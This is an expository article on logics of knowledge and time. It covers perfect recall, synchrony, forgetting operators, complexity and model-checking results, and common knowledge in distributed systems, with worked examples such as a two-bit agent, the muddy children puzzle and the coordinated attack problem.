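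Requiring a unique initial state adds no law to these systems, because any system can be given an extra moment at the start of every run, with a state that is the same in every run. Agents learn nothing from this moment about which run they are in. Formulas with no past-time operators keep their truth values at all the original moments. The construction also preserves perfect recall and synchrony. It does not preserve no learning in general, because agents may be able to tell runs apart as soon as the extra moment is over.

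The proofs for perfect recall also show why the two laws differ. To prove that KT2 suffices with synchrony, Halpern and colleagues take a formula that the axioms do not refute and build a system in which it is true at some point. They make each agent's local state a list of everything it has known at each step, which gives the agent perfect recall and a clock. They must then show that every situation the agent ought to consider possible has a full history matching the agent's list, and KT2 provides this history one step at a time, working backwards. Without synchrony, the list leaves out repetitions, so the matching history may be longer or shorter than the actual one. KT3 controls how the matching history passes through these extra or missing steps.

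These results are for linear time, where each formula concerns a single run. *Branching-time* logics add an operator for "however the run continues from here". Van der Meyden's lecture slides, *Properties of Knowledge and Time*, list complete axiom systems for this richer language. These systems need axioms for the new operator and one further law linking it to knowledge. Under this law, if the agent knows p now, it knows p now however the run continues, because its present local state is already settled. The laws for perfect recall are still KT3 without synchrony and KT2 with it.

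### A simpler law with past tense

KT3 is so complicated because it has to describe the agent's past in a language with only future operators. Suppose the language also has "p since q", meaning that q was true at some time up to now and that p has been true at every time after that. Halpern and colleagues then give a much simpler law for perfect recall:

(K p since K q) → K (K p since K q)

In words, if the agent has known p ever since it knew q, it knows that it has. At every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, it has been through the same sequence of local states. What it knows depends only on its local state, so it has also known the same things in the same order. The law is KT4 with "since" in place of "until", which shows how perfect recall mirrors no learning. Halpern and colleagues write that techniques like those in their paper would prove that this law, together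 with the usual axioms for knowledge and past time, is complete for perfect recall.

The traveller violates this law. Let p be a statement that cannot be false, and let q be "she is at the airport". At the hotel in run 2, she no longer knows that she once knew she was at the airport, although she did. KT1, which has only future operators, does not rule out this lapse. With past operators, synchrony also has its own law, that an agent always knows the time.

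### How hard it is to decide whether a law holds

A formula is *valid* for a class of systems if it is true at every point of every system in the class. The difficulty of deciding validity depends heavily on what the agents remember. The main results, which Halpern and colleagues summarize from Halpern and Vardi's classification, are as follows:

| Assumption | One agent | Two or more agents | Two or more agents with common knowledge |
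|---|---|---|---|
| None, or synchrony | Polynomial space | Polynomial space | Exponential time |
| Perfect recall, with or without synchrony | Double-exponential time | Non-elementary time | No complete axiom system |
| No learning, with or without synchrony | Exponential space | Non-elementary space | No complete axiom system |
| No learning, synchrony and a unique initial state | Exponential space | Exponential space | Exponential space |

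*Polynomial space* (PSPACE) means the memory a computer needs grows no faster than some power of the formula's length. Deciding validity without perfect recall is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable within this limit.

*Non-elementary* means that no fixed number of nested exponentials is an upper bound. With perfect recall, each switch from one agent's knowledge to another's adds one to the formula's *alternation depth* and adds an exponential to the bound. For example, "Alice knows that she knows p" has depth 1, and "Alice knows that Bob knows p" has depth 2. Starting from 5, one exponential gives 2⁵ = 32, a second gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a third gives a number with more than a billion digits.

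The required computation grows because the decision procedure has more histories to track. With perfect recall, what Alice knows depends on everything she has seen. If a formula concerns what she knows about Bob's knowledge, the procedure must also track how each history she considers possible would look to Bob. If the formula goes on to what Bob knows about her, the procedure needs another layer of tracking.

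A statement is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If agents need not have perfect recall, adding two axioms and one rule for common knowledge gives a complete system, and a computer can decide validity in exponential time. With perfect recall and at least two agents, no complete axiom system is possible. If one existed, a computer could list all its proofs and so, in time, every valid formula. No computer can do this, because the set of valid formulas is Π¹₁-complete, which makes it much harder than the halting problem.

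This result means that no single list of axioms implies all truths of this kind, but the guarantees all remain true. KT1 still holds for every agent with perfect recall, and KT2 holds for every agent with both perfect recall and synchrony. Common knowledge of a stable statement also lasts if all the agents have perfect recall, because each level of "everyone knows" is stable.

### Checking a particular system

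Engineers usually want to know whether a formula is true in one given system, not in all systems of some class. Checking this by computer is called *model checking*. The system is described by a finite list of states, the possible transitions between them, and what each agent can observe in each state.

Perfect recall seems to stand in the way, because the agent's memory grows without limit. For a single agent that knows the time, there is a way around this, which Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, describe. The algorithm keeps a set of the system states that the agent considers possible:

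1. Start with all the initial states that fit the agent's first observation.
2. At each step, replace every state in the set with all the states that could follow it.
3. Remove the states that do not fit the agent's new observation.

The agent knows a statement about the present state if it is true of every state in the set. A system with N states has at most 2ᴺ such sets, so the checker has only finitely many cases to consider. Perfect recall generally takes unbounded memory, but an agent that stored only the current set, and so lacked perfect recall, would lose only knowledge about the past. It would still know as much about the present state as an agent that kept a full log.

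For nested knowledge, the algorithm needs sets of states paired with other agents' sets, so each level of nesting can add another exponential. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) determines the exact complexity, which had been an open question for 20 years. For formulas of alternation depth k, model checking with perfect recall is complete for (k − 1)-fold exponential space. That is polynomial space at depth 1, exponential space at depth 2, and double-exponential space at depth 3. The result holds for the main linear-time and branching-time logics, whether or not the agents know the time.

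For agents with no memory beyond the present observation, linear-time model checking takes only polynomial space, even with common knowledge. This is no harder than checking a formula without knowledge operators. Model checking is about as easy for agents with a fixed amount of memory, since the modeller can write their memory into the states of the system. If they remember the last n states, the work needed for this translation grows exponentially with n. By contrast, common knowledge and perfect recall together make model checking undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Shilov and Garanina had found the same for branching-time logic in synchronous systems with at least two agents.

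The 2024 paper also shows that much of the difficulty comes from learning. If agents have perfect recall and synchrony but never learn, model checking needs only polynomial space, even with common knowledge. Without synchrony, it is still unknown whether model checking with common knowledge is decidable.

The worst cases need not arise in practice. Cohen and Lomuscio consider formulas about the past and present in synchronous systems with perfect recall. They call a formula *positive* if, roughly, it contains claims that agents know things but no claims that they don't. The time needed to check a fixed positive formula grows only polynomially with the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge claims are nested. For a fixed *negative* formula, which is only about what agents consider possible, the time grows exponentially.

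In one example, a sender waits for a random number of steps and then sends a bit, which arrives either immediately or one step late. The sender does not see the bit arrive, but one step after sending it, the sender knows that the receiver has it. The receiver does not know whether the bit was late, but after holding it for one step, the receiver knows that the sender knows. After n steps, and no sooner, there are n levels of "the receiver knows that the sender knows". Since the receiver keeps the bit, each level is knowledge of a stable statement, so it lasts. Cohen and Lomuscio say that many specifications in practice are either positive or negative.

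### Perfect recall in current verification work

Verification researchers still assume synchronous perfect recall, but it is one of several options. The 2024 paper notes that the model checker MCMAS uses agents without memory, while MCK also supports agents with a clock and agents with perfect recall, with or without synchrony. The paper also finds that all but one of the studies it cites on building strategies for goals about knowledge over time in games with imperfect information consider only synchronous perfect recall.

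Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, build the assumption into their definition of knowledge. An agent knows a statement at a given time if it is true at that time in every run in which the agent has made the same observations from the start. They use this definition to specify when a system is explainable. In their example, an applicant applies for a job in each round by choosing two attributes, a type of job and a gender, and gets an offer if both match the recruiter's preferences. The system is explainable if, whenever there is no offer, the applicant knows some combination of attributes that would have led to one. This holds if the applicant sees the recruiter's preferences after applying, but not if the preferences stay hidden. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can decide whether any system with finitely many states meets such requirements.

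Whether perfect recall is a safe assumption depends on what the analyst wants to show. It is the cautious assumption for secrecy, where the aim is to show that an attacker never learns a secret about the system. If an attacker who remembers every observation cannot work out the secret, neither can one who makes the same observations but remembers fewer of them, because forgetting can only add points to the attacker's information set. For explainability, the aim is to show that someone does know something, so perfect recall is the most favourable assumption. A requirement that holds for someone with perfect memory may fail for someone who forgets.

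In the hiring example this does little harm, because the applicant only needs to have seen the current round. But Finkbeiner and Siber intend their single applicant to represent a stream of different applicants. If an explanation depended on earlier rounds, each new applicant would count, under the definition, as having observed everything the earlier ones had.

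## What fails when an agent forgets

An agent forgets when local states that used to differ lead to the same later state. This happens to the agent in the two-bit example that keeps x and loses y at time 2, because its four local states at time 1 merge into two:

| Run | Local state at time 1 | Local state at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| r00 | (1, 00) | (2, x = 0) |
| r01 | (1, 01) | (2, x = 0) |
| r10 | (1, 10) | (2, x = 1) |
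| r11 | (1, 11) | (2, x = 1) |

After time 2, only the clock reading changes. The system is still synchronous, so any failure comes from the loss of memory alone.

### Which laws fail, and for which statements

Take run r10, where y = 0.

1. At time 1, the agent's information set contains only (r10, 1). The agent knows that y = 0, that y will be 0 one step later, and that y will always be 0.
2. At time 2, the information set contains (r10, 2) and (r11, 2). Since y = 1 at the second of these points, the agent no longer knows that y = 0.
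3. So K next (y = 0) is true at (r10, 1) but next K(y = 0) is false, and KT2 fails. K always (y = 0) is true there but always K(y = 0) is false, so KT1 fails as well.

The statement y = 0 is run-based and therefore stable, so the guarantee about stable statements fails along with KT1. The proofs of both laws require a point in r11 that the agent cannot distinguish from (r10, 1), and no such point exists.

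KT1 and KT2 still hold for every statement whose truth depends only on x and the time. Run r11 has become possible again, but x has the same value in r11 as in r10, and the same is true in the other runs.

When the agent forgets y, it may keep or lose its knowledge of a statement about both bits. In r10 it knows at time 1 that at least one bit is 1, and it still knows this at time 2 because it remembers that x = 1. In r01 it also knows this at time 1, but at time 2 it remembers only that x = 0, so it considers r00 possible again and no longer knows that at least one bit is 1.

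Like the traveller at home, the agent considers every run possible at time 0. If it knows then that a fact will always be true, that fact holds throughout every run, so merging states cannot make the agent doubt it. In this example, forgetting can only undo what the agent learned by reading the bits.

### What the agent knows about its own loss

At time 2 in r10, the agent doesn't know that it once knew y = 0, because in r11 it knew y = 1 instead. But in both runs it knew the value of y at time 1, so it knows that it once knew the value. By negative introspection, it also knows that it doesn't know the value now, so it knows that it has forgotten it.

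Whether the agent can tell that it has forgotten y depends on which runs are in the system. If the system also includes runs in which the sensor misses y at time 1 and the agent still ends up in the state (2, x = 1), then in that state the agent cannot tell whether it has forgotten y or never knew it.

The agent can also know in advance that it will forget. At time 1 in r10, it knows that one step later y will be 0 and it will not know that y is 0. An agent with perfect recall and synchrony can never know this about itself. If it did, then by KT2 it would know one step later that "y is 0 and I do not know that y is 0", which is a Moore sentence that no agent can know about itself.

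### Why standard update logics leave forgetting out

*Dynamic epistemic logic* describes changes in knowledge by applying events to a model, whereas the logic of runs starts from complete histories. The model consists of possible worlds, with a link between any two that an agent cannot distinguish. An event model lists the events that might happen, the condition under which each can happen, and the pairs of events the agent cannot tell apart. The simplest case is a truthful public announcement, which deletes every world where the announced statement is false.

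The general operation is the *product update*. It produces a model whose worlds are pairs (w, e), where e is an event that can happen in w. The agent cannot distinguish (w, e) from (v, f) if and only if it could not distinguish w from v before the update and cannot distinguish e from f.

Under this definition, an agent cannot forget. If the agent can tell r10 from r11 at time 1, it can tell (r10, e) from (r11, f) for any events e and f. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) describes the same limitation for beliefs: the standard framework works by eliminating possibilities, so it cannot model an agent that gives up a belief about a fact.

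A theorem by van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, shows exactly what kind of agent the framework presupposes. They start from an initial model and a *protocol*, a set of permitted sequences of event models, and apply the product update again and again. The result is a temporal model whose points are finite histories of events. Every temporal model produced this way has five properties:

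- **Stable facts.** Events change what agents know but leave the basic facts alone.
- **Synchrony.** Histories that an agent cannot distinguish have the same length.
- **Perfect recall.** If an agent cannot distinguish history h followed by event e from history h′ followed by event e′, then it could not distinguish h from h′.
- **No miracles.** If an agent cannot distinguish h from h′, and somewhere else in the model it fails to tell histories ending in e and e′ apart, then it cannot distinguish h followed by e from h′ followed by e′.
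- **Invariance under bisimulation.** If an event can happen after one history, it can also happen after any bisimilar one.

The condition for perfect recall compares histories one step at a time, which makes sense only in synchronous systems. Witzel shows that in asynchronous systems the condition excludes some agents that have perfect recall.

"No miracles" allows an agent to learn, but only by observing events it can tell apart. In the two-bit example, the agent can distinguish "the agent reads 10" from "the agent reads 11". If the only event in every run were a clock tick, an agent that came to know both bits after it would violate "no miracles", because it could not have learned which of the four runs it was in from an event that happened in all of them.

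Two histories are *bisimilar* if the same basic facts hold after both, and every history an agent considers possible after one is bisimilar to some history it considers possible after the other. Bisimilar histories satisfy the same formulas about facts and knowledge. In dynamic epistemic logic, the condition for an event is such a formula, so the event can occur after both histories or after neither.

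The last two conditions are local, meaning they apply only to histories connected by a chain of points that one agent or another cannot distinguish.

Conversely, if a temporal model has all five properties, and at each length an event can follow only finitely many histories, then some initial model and protocol generate it. The proof takes the histories of length one as the initial model. For each later length, it builds an event model from the events that occur there, and links two events if some pair of indistinguishable histories ends in them. Perfect recall ensures that the product update reproduces every link in the temporal model, and "no miracles" ensures that it adds no others. If the protocol may differ from one initial world to another, neither invariance under bisimulation nor the finiteness condition is needed.

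The agent that forgets y violates perfect recall, so no protocol generates its history. Van Benthem's group also connects these conditions to the central axiom of dynamic epistemic logic, which swaps the order of knowledge and events much as KT2 and KT5 swap K and "next". One direction of the axiom corresponds to perfect recall, meaning that whatever the agent considers possible after an event developed from something it considered possible before. The other corresponds to "no miracles", which is weaker than KT5 because it lets the agent learn from events it can tell apart.

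### Persistence and forgetting in the situation calculus

The *situation calculus* is a logical language for reasoning about actions, which researchers in artificial intelligence use for robots, among other things. A situation is a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Scherl and Levesque added knowledge to it in 1993. Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting in Action*, restate the axiom on which that account rests. After performing a in s, the agent considers possible exactly those situations do(a, s′) for which:

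- it considered s′ possible in s,
- a could be performed in s′, and
- s′ agrees with s on whatever a senses.

Knowledge therefore persists through actions. If the agent knows p in s, and a never makes p false, the agent still knows p after performing a, by the same argument as for KT2. The agent always knows which actions it has performed, and therefore how many, which gives it synchrony.

Rajaratnam and colleagues wanted to drop this guarantee. A robot with limited memory can't keep everything it learns, and some security protocols require forgetting, which an agent with perfect recall can't do. For example, an analysis of credit card payments may need to model a vendor that does not retain the customer's card details.

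In their running example, a robot has to get through a closed door with a keypad. It knows that the combination is C1 or C2. It senses that the door is closed, downloads the combination, opens the door, and goes in. Then it performs the action forget(getkey), where getkey is the download. The definition of knowledge works as follows:

1. A background relation links situations that result from the same actions, starting from initial situations the robot could not distinguish. Sensing has no effect on this relation.
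2. A sensing action blocks the link between two situations if they disagree about what it senses.
3. Forgetting a sensing action removes the blocks that earlier performances of that action created.

The robot knows whatever is true in all situations that still have an unblocked link to the actual one. After forget(getkey), it considers both combinations possible again even though the combination never changes, so the law of persistence fails for this action. The robot still knows that the door is open. It also remembers downloading the combination, since its past actions are part of every situation it considers possible. Rajaratnam and colleagues compare this to losing a fact from semantic memory while keeping the episode in which one learned it. The agent that knows it has forgotten y is in the same position.

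The robot forgets the result of an action, not a fact as such, so it may still know the fact from another source. If it had also read the combination off a note, it would still know the combination from that reading. The robot also cannot forget what an action's success implies. After walking through a doorway, it considers possible only situations in which the door was open, because the background relation keeps only situations where the action could be performed.

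### Logics with a forgetting operator

Other logics add an operator for forgetting to the language. They differ in where the extra possibilities come from, and this affects which laws still hold.

Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills*, model forgetting by making worlds already in the model indistinguishable to the agent. Each pair of worlds is labeled with the set of skills that do not distinguish them, and an agent cannot tell the two apart if all its skills are in that set. "Downskilling" removes skills from the agent. In the two-bit example, if one skill is recalling x and another is recalling y, only the second distinguishes r10 from r11, so an agent that loses it can no longer tell them apart.

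Removing skills can never add knowledge of plain facts, because it only adds links between worlds. Giving the same skills back restores the old model, and with it everything the agent knew. The agent in state (2, x = 1) cannot recover its knowledge this way, since it would have to read y again. Liang and Wáng count positions and privileges as skills, as well as abilities, and their example is access to the records on the Kennedy assassination. Someone who loses such access loses knowledge, but the information still exists elsewhere.

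A statement is forgettable if removing some set of skills could leave the agent not knowing it. An agent with no skills cannot tell any two worlds apart, so every plain fact that is false in at least one world of the model is forgettable. The situation calculus has a similar limit, because its sensing and forgetting can affect only facts that differ between situations linked by the background relation.

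Fernández-Duque, Nepomuceno-Fernández and colleagues (2015), in *Forgetting complex propositions*, create new worlds instead. To make an agent forget whether y = 1, their operator keeps the original model and adds two copies, setting y = 0 in every world of one and y = 1 in every world of the other. The agent cannot tell the copies apart. If it knew that x = 1 and y = 0, it now considers both values of y possible but still knows that x = 1.

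An agent can forget a complex statement in more than one way. Suppose the agent knows that two bits, x and y, are both 1, and then forgets whether both are 1. It must now consider possible a world where they are not, which can happen if it forgets the value of x or the value of y. Fernández–Duque and colleagues change as little as possible and don't choose between the two. A statement counts as true after the forgetting only if it is true whichever way the agent forgets. So the agent will still know that at least one bit is 1, but it may not know that x = 1, and it may not know that y = 1.

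Their operator always makes an agent with consistent knowledge forget whether a statement is true, provided the statement is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction. Afterwards the agent knows neither the statement nor its negation. A separate operator makes the agent forget only that a statement is true, so an agent that knew the statement was false still knows that.

Forgetting a statement and then its negation is not the same as forgetting whether the statement is true. Suppose the agent knows that two bits, x and y, are both 0. Forgetting "the bits are not both 1" adds the possibility 11. Forgetting "both bits are 1" can then add a copy of every world with y set to 0, and the copy of 11 becomes 10. Forgetting both statements at once starts only from the original world 00, so it never produces 10.

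This logic also has a law of recovery. If an agent knows a statement, forgets that it is true, and then hears a truthful announcement of it, everything that held before the forgetting holds again, including any other knowledge the agent had lost. This happens because the statement is false in every world that forgetting added, so the announcement deletes those worlds. Logicians who study how agents give up beliefs have long argued about whether recovery is always reasonable.

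Fernández–Duque and colleagues also show that a product update can produce their operator, using events that change facts. One event leaves everything alone, another sets y to 0, and another sets y to 1, and the agent cannot tell which has happened. This is consistent with the argument that product updates cannot model forgetting, because the agent keeps perfect recall. In every history it considers possible, y had its original value one step earlier, so the agent still knows what y was and is only unsure whether y has changed since. An agent that has lost its record of a bit that never changes no longer knows what the bit was. Expressing this difference would take past-tense operators, which the language lacks.

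*Introspective Forgetting* studies the simpler case of forgetting basic facts, focusing on agents' awareness of their own and each other's resulting ignorance. It compares this kind of forgetting with becoming unaware of a fact altogether, where beliefs that do not involve the forgotten fact remain true.

An agent can also give up a belief for a reason, without forgetting anything. In an example from Belardinelli and Zhang, Alice believes that she locked her office, but suspends judgment when Bob tells her that the door might be open. The usual approach in dynamic epistemic logic ranks worlds by plausibility, and Alice gives up the belief when an open door seems at least as plausible as a locked one. Belardinelli and Zhang show that this approach cannot represent some cases like Alice's, where the agent drops a belief without adopting any new belief about the facts. If the agent believes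 a statement, their own operator adds worlds where that statement is false. Otherwise, it does nothing. The operator satisfies only some of the standard properties of giving up a belief, and under certain conditions the agent still believes the statement afterward.

van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, have an operator for "after every way of becoming less informed". A less informed model must match every possibility in the old one, and it may contain others. Losing nothing counts as one of the ways, and two losses in a row amount to a single loss. Any two ways of losing information can also continue to a common end, since in the extreme case all agents consider every combination of basic facts possible. These laws say little about which knowledge lasts. What does last is ignorance of plain facts, because an agent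 that considers y = 1 possible still considers it possible after any loss. The results cover arbitrary links between worlds, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues leave the extension to knowledge with the S5 properties for later work.

### Remembering only the latest observations

None of these operators expresses how much an agent must remember to keep a particular piece of knowledge. A simple assumption between perfect recall and no memory is that the agent's local state consists of its last k observations in order, with or without a clock.

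Suppose an observation guarantees a stable statement p, meaning that p is true at every point where the agent has just made that observation. If the agent makes the observation at time m, it knows p from time m to at least time m + k − 1. This is because at time m + i, for any i < k, the observation is still in the agent's memory, i places from the end. So at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the current one, it made the same observation i steps earlier. Since p was true then and is stable, it is still true.

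An agent with limited memory can lose knowledge when it forgets the observation that supported it. Suppose a lamp is on only at time 3, and the agent remembers its last three observations. At times 3, 4 and 5, it knows that the lamp has been on at least once. At time 6 it remembers only "off, off, off", and it no longer knows this. An agent that remembers its last k observations keeps its knowledge of p as long as it makes an observation that guarantees p at least once every k steps.

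An agent that draws a conclusion from several observations loses that conclusion once it forgets the oldest observation it needs, unless its local state also records the conclusion itself. In the puzzle with six coins, an agent that remembers only its last two weighings can work out from them that coin 1 is false. If it then weighs coin 3 against coin 4 and they balance, it forgets the result of the first weighing and no longer knows that coin 1 is false.

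### Remembering a chosen set of statements

Another option is to require the agent to remember only certain things. Given a set of run-based statements, the *profile* of a run is the list of statements in the set that are true in that run. The agent has *recall for the set* if, once it has ruled out every run with a given profile, it never again considers a run with that profile possible. The agent may forget anything else.

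An agent with recall for the set never loses knowledge of a statement whose truth depends only on the profile. Suppose it knows such a statement q at time m. Then q is true for every profile it considers possible at m. Every profile it considers possible at a later time is one of these, so it still knows q. The proof does not need synchrony, because a run has the same profile at every time.

No weaker condition gives this guarantee. Let q be the statement that the actual profile is one of those the agent considers possible at time m. The agent knows q at m. If it later considered some other profile possible, it would no longer know q.

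The agent that loses y has recall for the set containing only x = 1, because its possible profiles fall from two to one at time 1 and stay at one. It does not have recall for the set containing x = 1 and y = 1, because in r10 the profile with both bits equal to 1 becomes possible again at time 2.

The guarantee covers combinations of the statements as well as the individual statements. Suppose an agent knows that at least one of the bits x and y is 1, but not which. If it has recall for the statements x = 1 and y = 1, it keeps this knowledge. If it only had to keep the individual statements it already knew, it could lose this knowledge, because it knows neither x = 1 nor y = 1.

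The definition must change for stable statements that can become true during a run, such as "the lamp has been on at least once". The profile of a point now consists of the chosen statements that are true there. Every profile the agent considers possible later must contain all the statements of some profile it considered possible earlier. The agent then keeps its knowledge of anything built from the chosen statements with "and" and "or", since such a combination stays true as more of them become true. Perfect recall implies this condition for every set of stable statements.

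An agent with recall for a set keeps what it knows about that set, but it may later learn less than it would have with perfect recall. In the coin puzzle, suppose the agent remembers what it learns about which coin is false but forgets what it learns about whether that coin is light or heavy. After the first weighing, it remembers that the false coin is 1, 2 or 5. After the second, it knows that coin 1 is light or coin 2 is heavy, but it cannot tell which, even though it has forgotten nothing about which coin is false. If it also remembers from the first weighing that coin 1 or 2 would be light and coin 5 would be heavy, the second weighing shows that coin 1 is false.

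## What fails when an agent does not know the time

An agent with perfect recall but no clock is better off than an agent that forgets. KT1 and the guarantee about stable statements still hold, because their proofs do not use synchrony. KT2 fails, and a system with one run is enough to show this.

Suppose the agent's local state never changes, and let p be "at least one step has passed". Then p is false at time 0 and true at every later time. The agent has perfect recall because it has only ever been in one local state.

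1. The agent cannot distinguish any two points, so its information set always contains every point of the run.
2. "Next p" is true at all these points, so K next p is true at time 0.
3. At time 1, p is true, but the agent still considers time 0 possible, where p is false. So next K p is false at time 0.

The same happens at every later time. The agent always knows that p will be true one step later but never knows that p is true. The proof of KT2 fails where it assumes that every point the agent cannot distinguish from (r, 1) also has time 1.

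The statement p is stable, but the agent never knows p and so cannot forget it. Without a clock, the agent cannot turn what it knows about the future into knowledge about the present.

For stable statements, any change in the agent's local state solves this problem. Suppose an agent with perfect recall is in state s and knows that a stable statement p will be true one step later. Once it moves to another state, it remembers having been in s, so at every point it considers possible, at least one step has passed since then. Because p was true after that step and is stable, the agent knows p. For example, suppose someone in a silent, dark room knows that her tea will be ready one step later. As soon as she hears a sound, she will know that it is ready.

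### Dated facts and facts about now

When a statement can become false again, an agent without a clock can lose knowledge of it that a clock would have preserved. Suppose a timer switches off a lamp at a step that varies between runs. The agent cannot see the lamp, but it has a clock. At step 5, it reads that the timer will switch the lamp off at step 9. Then the clock's display goes blank. From step 6 onwards, the agent's local state is always "blank display, lamp goes off at 9", so it no longer knows whether the lamp is on.

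At step 5, the agent knows that the lamp is on and that it will still be on one step later. At step 6, the lamp is on, but the agent no longer knows this, because for all it knows, step 9 has already come. It still knows that the lamp is on at steps 5 to 8 and off at step 9.

Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, have an operator for such dated facts. "p at t" is true at every point of a run in which p is true at time t. Two laws describe it:

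- If the time is t, then p is true exactly when "p at t" is true.
- Adding a second date to a dated statement changes nothing.

A dated statement therefore has the same truth value throughout a run, which makes it run-based. An agent with perfect recall that knows such a statement will always know it, with or without a clock. The agent with the blank display knows "the lamp is on at 6", but the first law lets it conclude that the lamp is on only if it also knows that the time is 6.

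An agent that never had a clock may have few dated facts to keep. If the log of changes from the earlier lamp example is "off, on", the agent knows the order of events, but the only dated fact it knows is that the lamp was off at time 0.

Agents can also safely pass dated facts on to each other. Ben-Zvi and Moses consider a protocol in which every agent sends its whole local state to its neighbours at every step. If Alice knows p at time t and the news reaches Bob later, Bob then knows that p was true at t. He may not know that p is still true, because it may have become false while the news was travelling.

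### Laws for knowing the time

Synchrony by itself adds no law to a language with only future operators. French, van der Meyden and Reynolds (2005), in *Axioms for Logics of Knowledge and Past Time*, show what changes when the language can also refer to the past. One of their operators, "weak yesterday p", is true if p was true one step earlier or if there was no earlier step. "Weak yesterday false", where "false" stands for a contradiction, is therefore true only at time 0. From this one can build a formula for "the time is 1", then one for "the time is 2", and so on. A system is synchronous exactly when, for every n and every agent, the following is true at all its points:

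If the time is n, the agent knows that the time is n.

Adding these formulas as axioms would not give a complete system, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. An agent whose clock works up to step n and then goes blank satisfies all the formulas up to n, but after that it may not know whether the time is odd or even. In a synchronous system, an agent that considers it possible that the time is even knows that it is even. French and colleagues express this with two statements, x and y. If the agent considers it possible that x is true now and has alternated between true and false since time 0, starting with true, then the agent knows that if y has alternated in the same way, y is true now.

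To derive all such laws, French and colleagues add two rules of inference:

- **SYNC.** If one can prove that α implies β, and α and β have no basic statements in common, then one may infer that α implies K β.
- **AUT.** If one can prove β from the assumption that some new basic statements, which do not occur in β, behave like a clock, then one may infer β without the assumption.

The first rule works because two formulas with no shared vocabulary can be connected only through the time, except in trivial cases where α is never true or β is always true. An agent that knows the time can make the same connection. For example, "the time is 3" contains no basic statements and implies itself, so the rule gives "if the time is 3, the agent knows that the time is 3".

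The clock in the second rule is a finite-state machine that counts exactly up to some number and then cycles. Adding such a machine to a proof is harmless, because one could add it to any system without changing anything else.

Requiring a unique initial state also adds a law in this language. If some agent knew α at time 0, then every agent knows that α was true at time 0. The law holds because no agent can tell the runs apart at time 0, so anything an agent knows then is true at the start of every run. French and colleagues prove completeness for synchrony and for unique initial states separately, and leave combinations for later work.

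### Common knowledge requires simultaneity

The lack of a shared clock also limits what multiple agents can know about each other. The strongest kind of group knowledge is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a well-known puzzle as an illustration. In the puzzle's smallest interesting version, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time.

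Both children already knew what their father announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because for all she knew her own forehead was clean. Without the announcement, they would have answered no forever.

In terms of points, p is common knowledge if it is true at every point one can reach from the present one by a chain of steps, where each step leads to a point that some agent in the group cannot distinguish from the last. It follows that if p is common knowledge, every agent in the group knows that it is. Halpern and Moses use this to show that common knowledge must arise for everyone at once:

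1. Suppose p is not common knowledge at time m but is common knowledge at time m + 1.
2. Suppose also that some agent in the group has the same local state at both times.
3. At time m + 1, this agent knows that p is common knowledge. Its knowledge depends only on its local state, so it already knew this at time m.
4. Whatever an agent knows is true, so p was already common knowledge at time m, which contradicts the first assumption.

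For a fact to become common knowledge, every agent's local state must change in the same step, which is hard to arrange with messages. Halpern and Moses describe two processors, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends D2 a message that does not mention the time, and has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 does not know when R2 sent the message, so it has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so it never becomes common knowledge that R2 sent the message.

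A shared clock alone would not help, because D2 still could not tell a message that arrived instantly from one that R2 sent ε seconds earlier. But if R2 also includes the sending time in the message, the sending becomes common knowledge ε seconds after that time. Both processors then know that the latest possible arrival time has passed, and each knows that the other knows it. The sending would also become common knowledge after ε seconds if messages always took exactly that long.

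Even with perfect clocks, agents cannot gain common knowledge through messages that may get lost. In the *coordinated attack* problem, two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will. Suppose a plan led both to attack after a certain number of messages had arrived. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the receiver would have to attack even if it had been lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and by the same argument so were all the others. But the generals have no plan to attack without any messages, so they never attack.

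The generals' problem is a lack of common knowledge. If they attack only together, and each decides on the basis of his own local state, then whenever they attack, each knows that both are attacking, which makes the attack common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may get lost or take arbitrarily long, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. A shared clock can still make it common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

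In practice, it is usually slightly uncertain when each processor starts and how long each message takes. Treating time as continuous, Halpern and Moses prove that in systems with such uncertainty, a statement is common knowledge at any time exactly when it was common knowledge at time 0, so the agents can neither gain nor lose common knowledge. Strictly speaking, this also applies to the two children, who may not take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

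### Weaker forms of common knowledge

People and computers routinely coordinate successfully, and Halpern and Moses explain this partly by noting that most tasks do not require exact simultaneity. They define three weaker states, each supporting a looser kind of coordination.

Ordinary common knowledge of p is the weakest statement X for which X is equivalent to "everyone knows both p and X". The weaker forms keep this definition and change only when each agent must have the knowledge:

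| Form | When each agent knows both p and X | Coordination it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Now | Everyone acts at the same moment |
| ε-common knowledge | At some moment within one interval of length ε that includes now | Everyone acts within ε of each other |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time in the run | Everyone acts sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When its own clock reads T | Everyone acts at the same reading of their own clocks |

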